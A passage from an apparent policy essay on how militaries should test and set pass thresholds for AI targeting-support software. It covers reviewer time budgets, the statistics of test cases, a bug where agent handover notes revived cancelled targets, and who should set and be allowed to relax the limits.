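| Synchronisation | Keep at least 18 of 20 linked pairs together above the cutoff, such as a radar and the launcher it guides | 19 kept together | Pass |
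| Deconfliction | Warn in all 15 cases where a friendly patrol's position is over ten minutes old | 14 warnings | Fail |

The program's average score is about 88 per cent, but each function needs to be judged separately because a well-chosen pair of targets does not make up for a patrol in the wrong place.

The three bridges came back because an agent had saved them as priorities in its handover notes, and the program treated the notes as new information. A one-day trial without a shift change would have missed this problem. To fix it, engineers would have to make sure that cancelling an order also cancels every stored copy, and then run the test again.

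The failure in prioritisation has a different cause, apparently a shortage of review time in busy periods. The eight reviewers have an average of 57.6 minutes for each nomination over a whole day (8 × 1,440 ÷ 200), but only 10 minutes in the busiest two hours, when 96 nominations arrive (8 × 120 ÷ 96). They caught 37 of the 40 errors planted in quiet periods but only 8 of the 20 planted in busy ones. A better model might help, but so would a cap on nominations per hour. If another trial showed that 20 minutes per nomination were enough, eight reviewers could take 24 an hour, half the number that arrived at the peak.

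Passes can mislead too. A program that misses 9.5 per cent of outside cases would still flag 30 out of 30 in about one trial in twenty, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a miss rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, the staff would need 299 cases without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Both calculations assume the cases are independent. Richard and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents, whose early steps affect later ones, so even 299 may be too few.

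### Where doctrine gives no number

The commander in this example had to invent the pass marks. NATO requires "reasonable certainty" about a target but does not convert it into a percentage. Its doctrine sets no minimum review time, no maximum share of wrong nominations and no threshold below which a low rejection rate would suggest that reviewers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues also do not specify how much an agent's behaviour may change before the force has to test it again.

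Experiments can supply some of these figures. A force could give reviewers 5, 10, 20 or 40 minutes to find the same planted errors, and choose the review time beyond which they find few more. But no experiment can determine how many wrong targets are tolerable, because that depends on how much risk to civilians the force should accept for a military gain.

The error rate of an unaided staff is a reasonable starting point for a limit, if anyone has measured it. The limit should also cover the number of errors, because a program that nominates more targets than the staff produces more errors at the same rate.

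### Who could set the thresholds

The commander knows the operation best, but is also under the most pressure to lower a pass mark the night before an attack. Richard and colleagues assign the decision to field a system to an authority, typically outside the test organisation, that weighs the results against operational need, cost and schedule. A defence ministry could set a minimum for that authority to apply. The Pentagon's yearly review of Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious time to do so, if the review extended the directive to headquarters software.

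Legislatures could also act. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Such a principle does not specify how long a reviewer should look at a target, and legislators are poorly placed to set that time themselves. They could still require the department to set it and report every exception to them.

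Rules of engagement suggest a workable division of authority, because commanders cannot loosen them on their own. A ministry could likewise set minimum review times and maximum error counts for each type of use. Commanders could tighten these limits freely but would need permission to relax them, and the request would leave a record. In a coalition, the allies would have to agree on the limits before building a joint target list. Otherwise, the program of the country with the loosest limits could fill the list.

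### The case against fixed thresholds

The United States argues that fixed formulas for human control could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. The argument is persuasive when the formula sets a number, such as a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. Twenty minutes may be too short to check an old record of a building in a city, but a ship's crew that spent that long reviewing an incoming missile would be killed. An error rate that is tolerable in a search for submarines in an empty sea could be unacceptable in a search for vehicles near a market.

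Numerical limits can also distort behaviour. Reviewers can meet a time limit by leaving a file open while they do something else. An enemy who learned the limit could move each missile launcher every 19 minutes. A force may therefore want to keep some figures secret, and it should test whether reviewers catch errors rather than rely on how long they take.

These objections apply to a single number for every weapon and setting, but not to numbers that vary by case, like the separation distances in NATO's sample airspace table. A similar table could require a recent image and a long review for a building, allow a shorter check for a moving launcher, and exempt incoming missiles from individual review if the force has tested the defensive system and cleared friendly aircraft from the area.

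Some situations will not fit any row, and a commander may have to choose a figure within an hour, with little evidence. The force could still require the commander to record the figure and the reason before the attack. If the commander wrote that reviewers would get five minutes for each target because launchers were about to fire, investigators could later check whether there were any launchers and whether the reviewers got that time.
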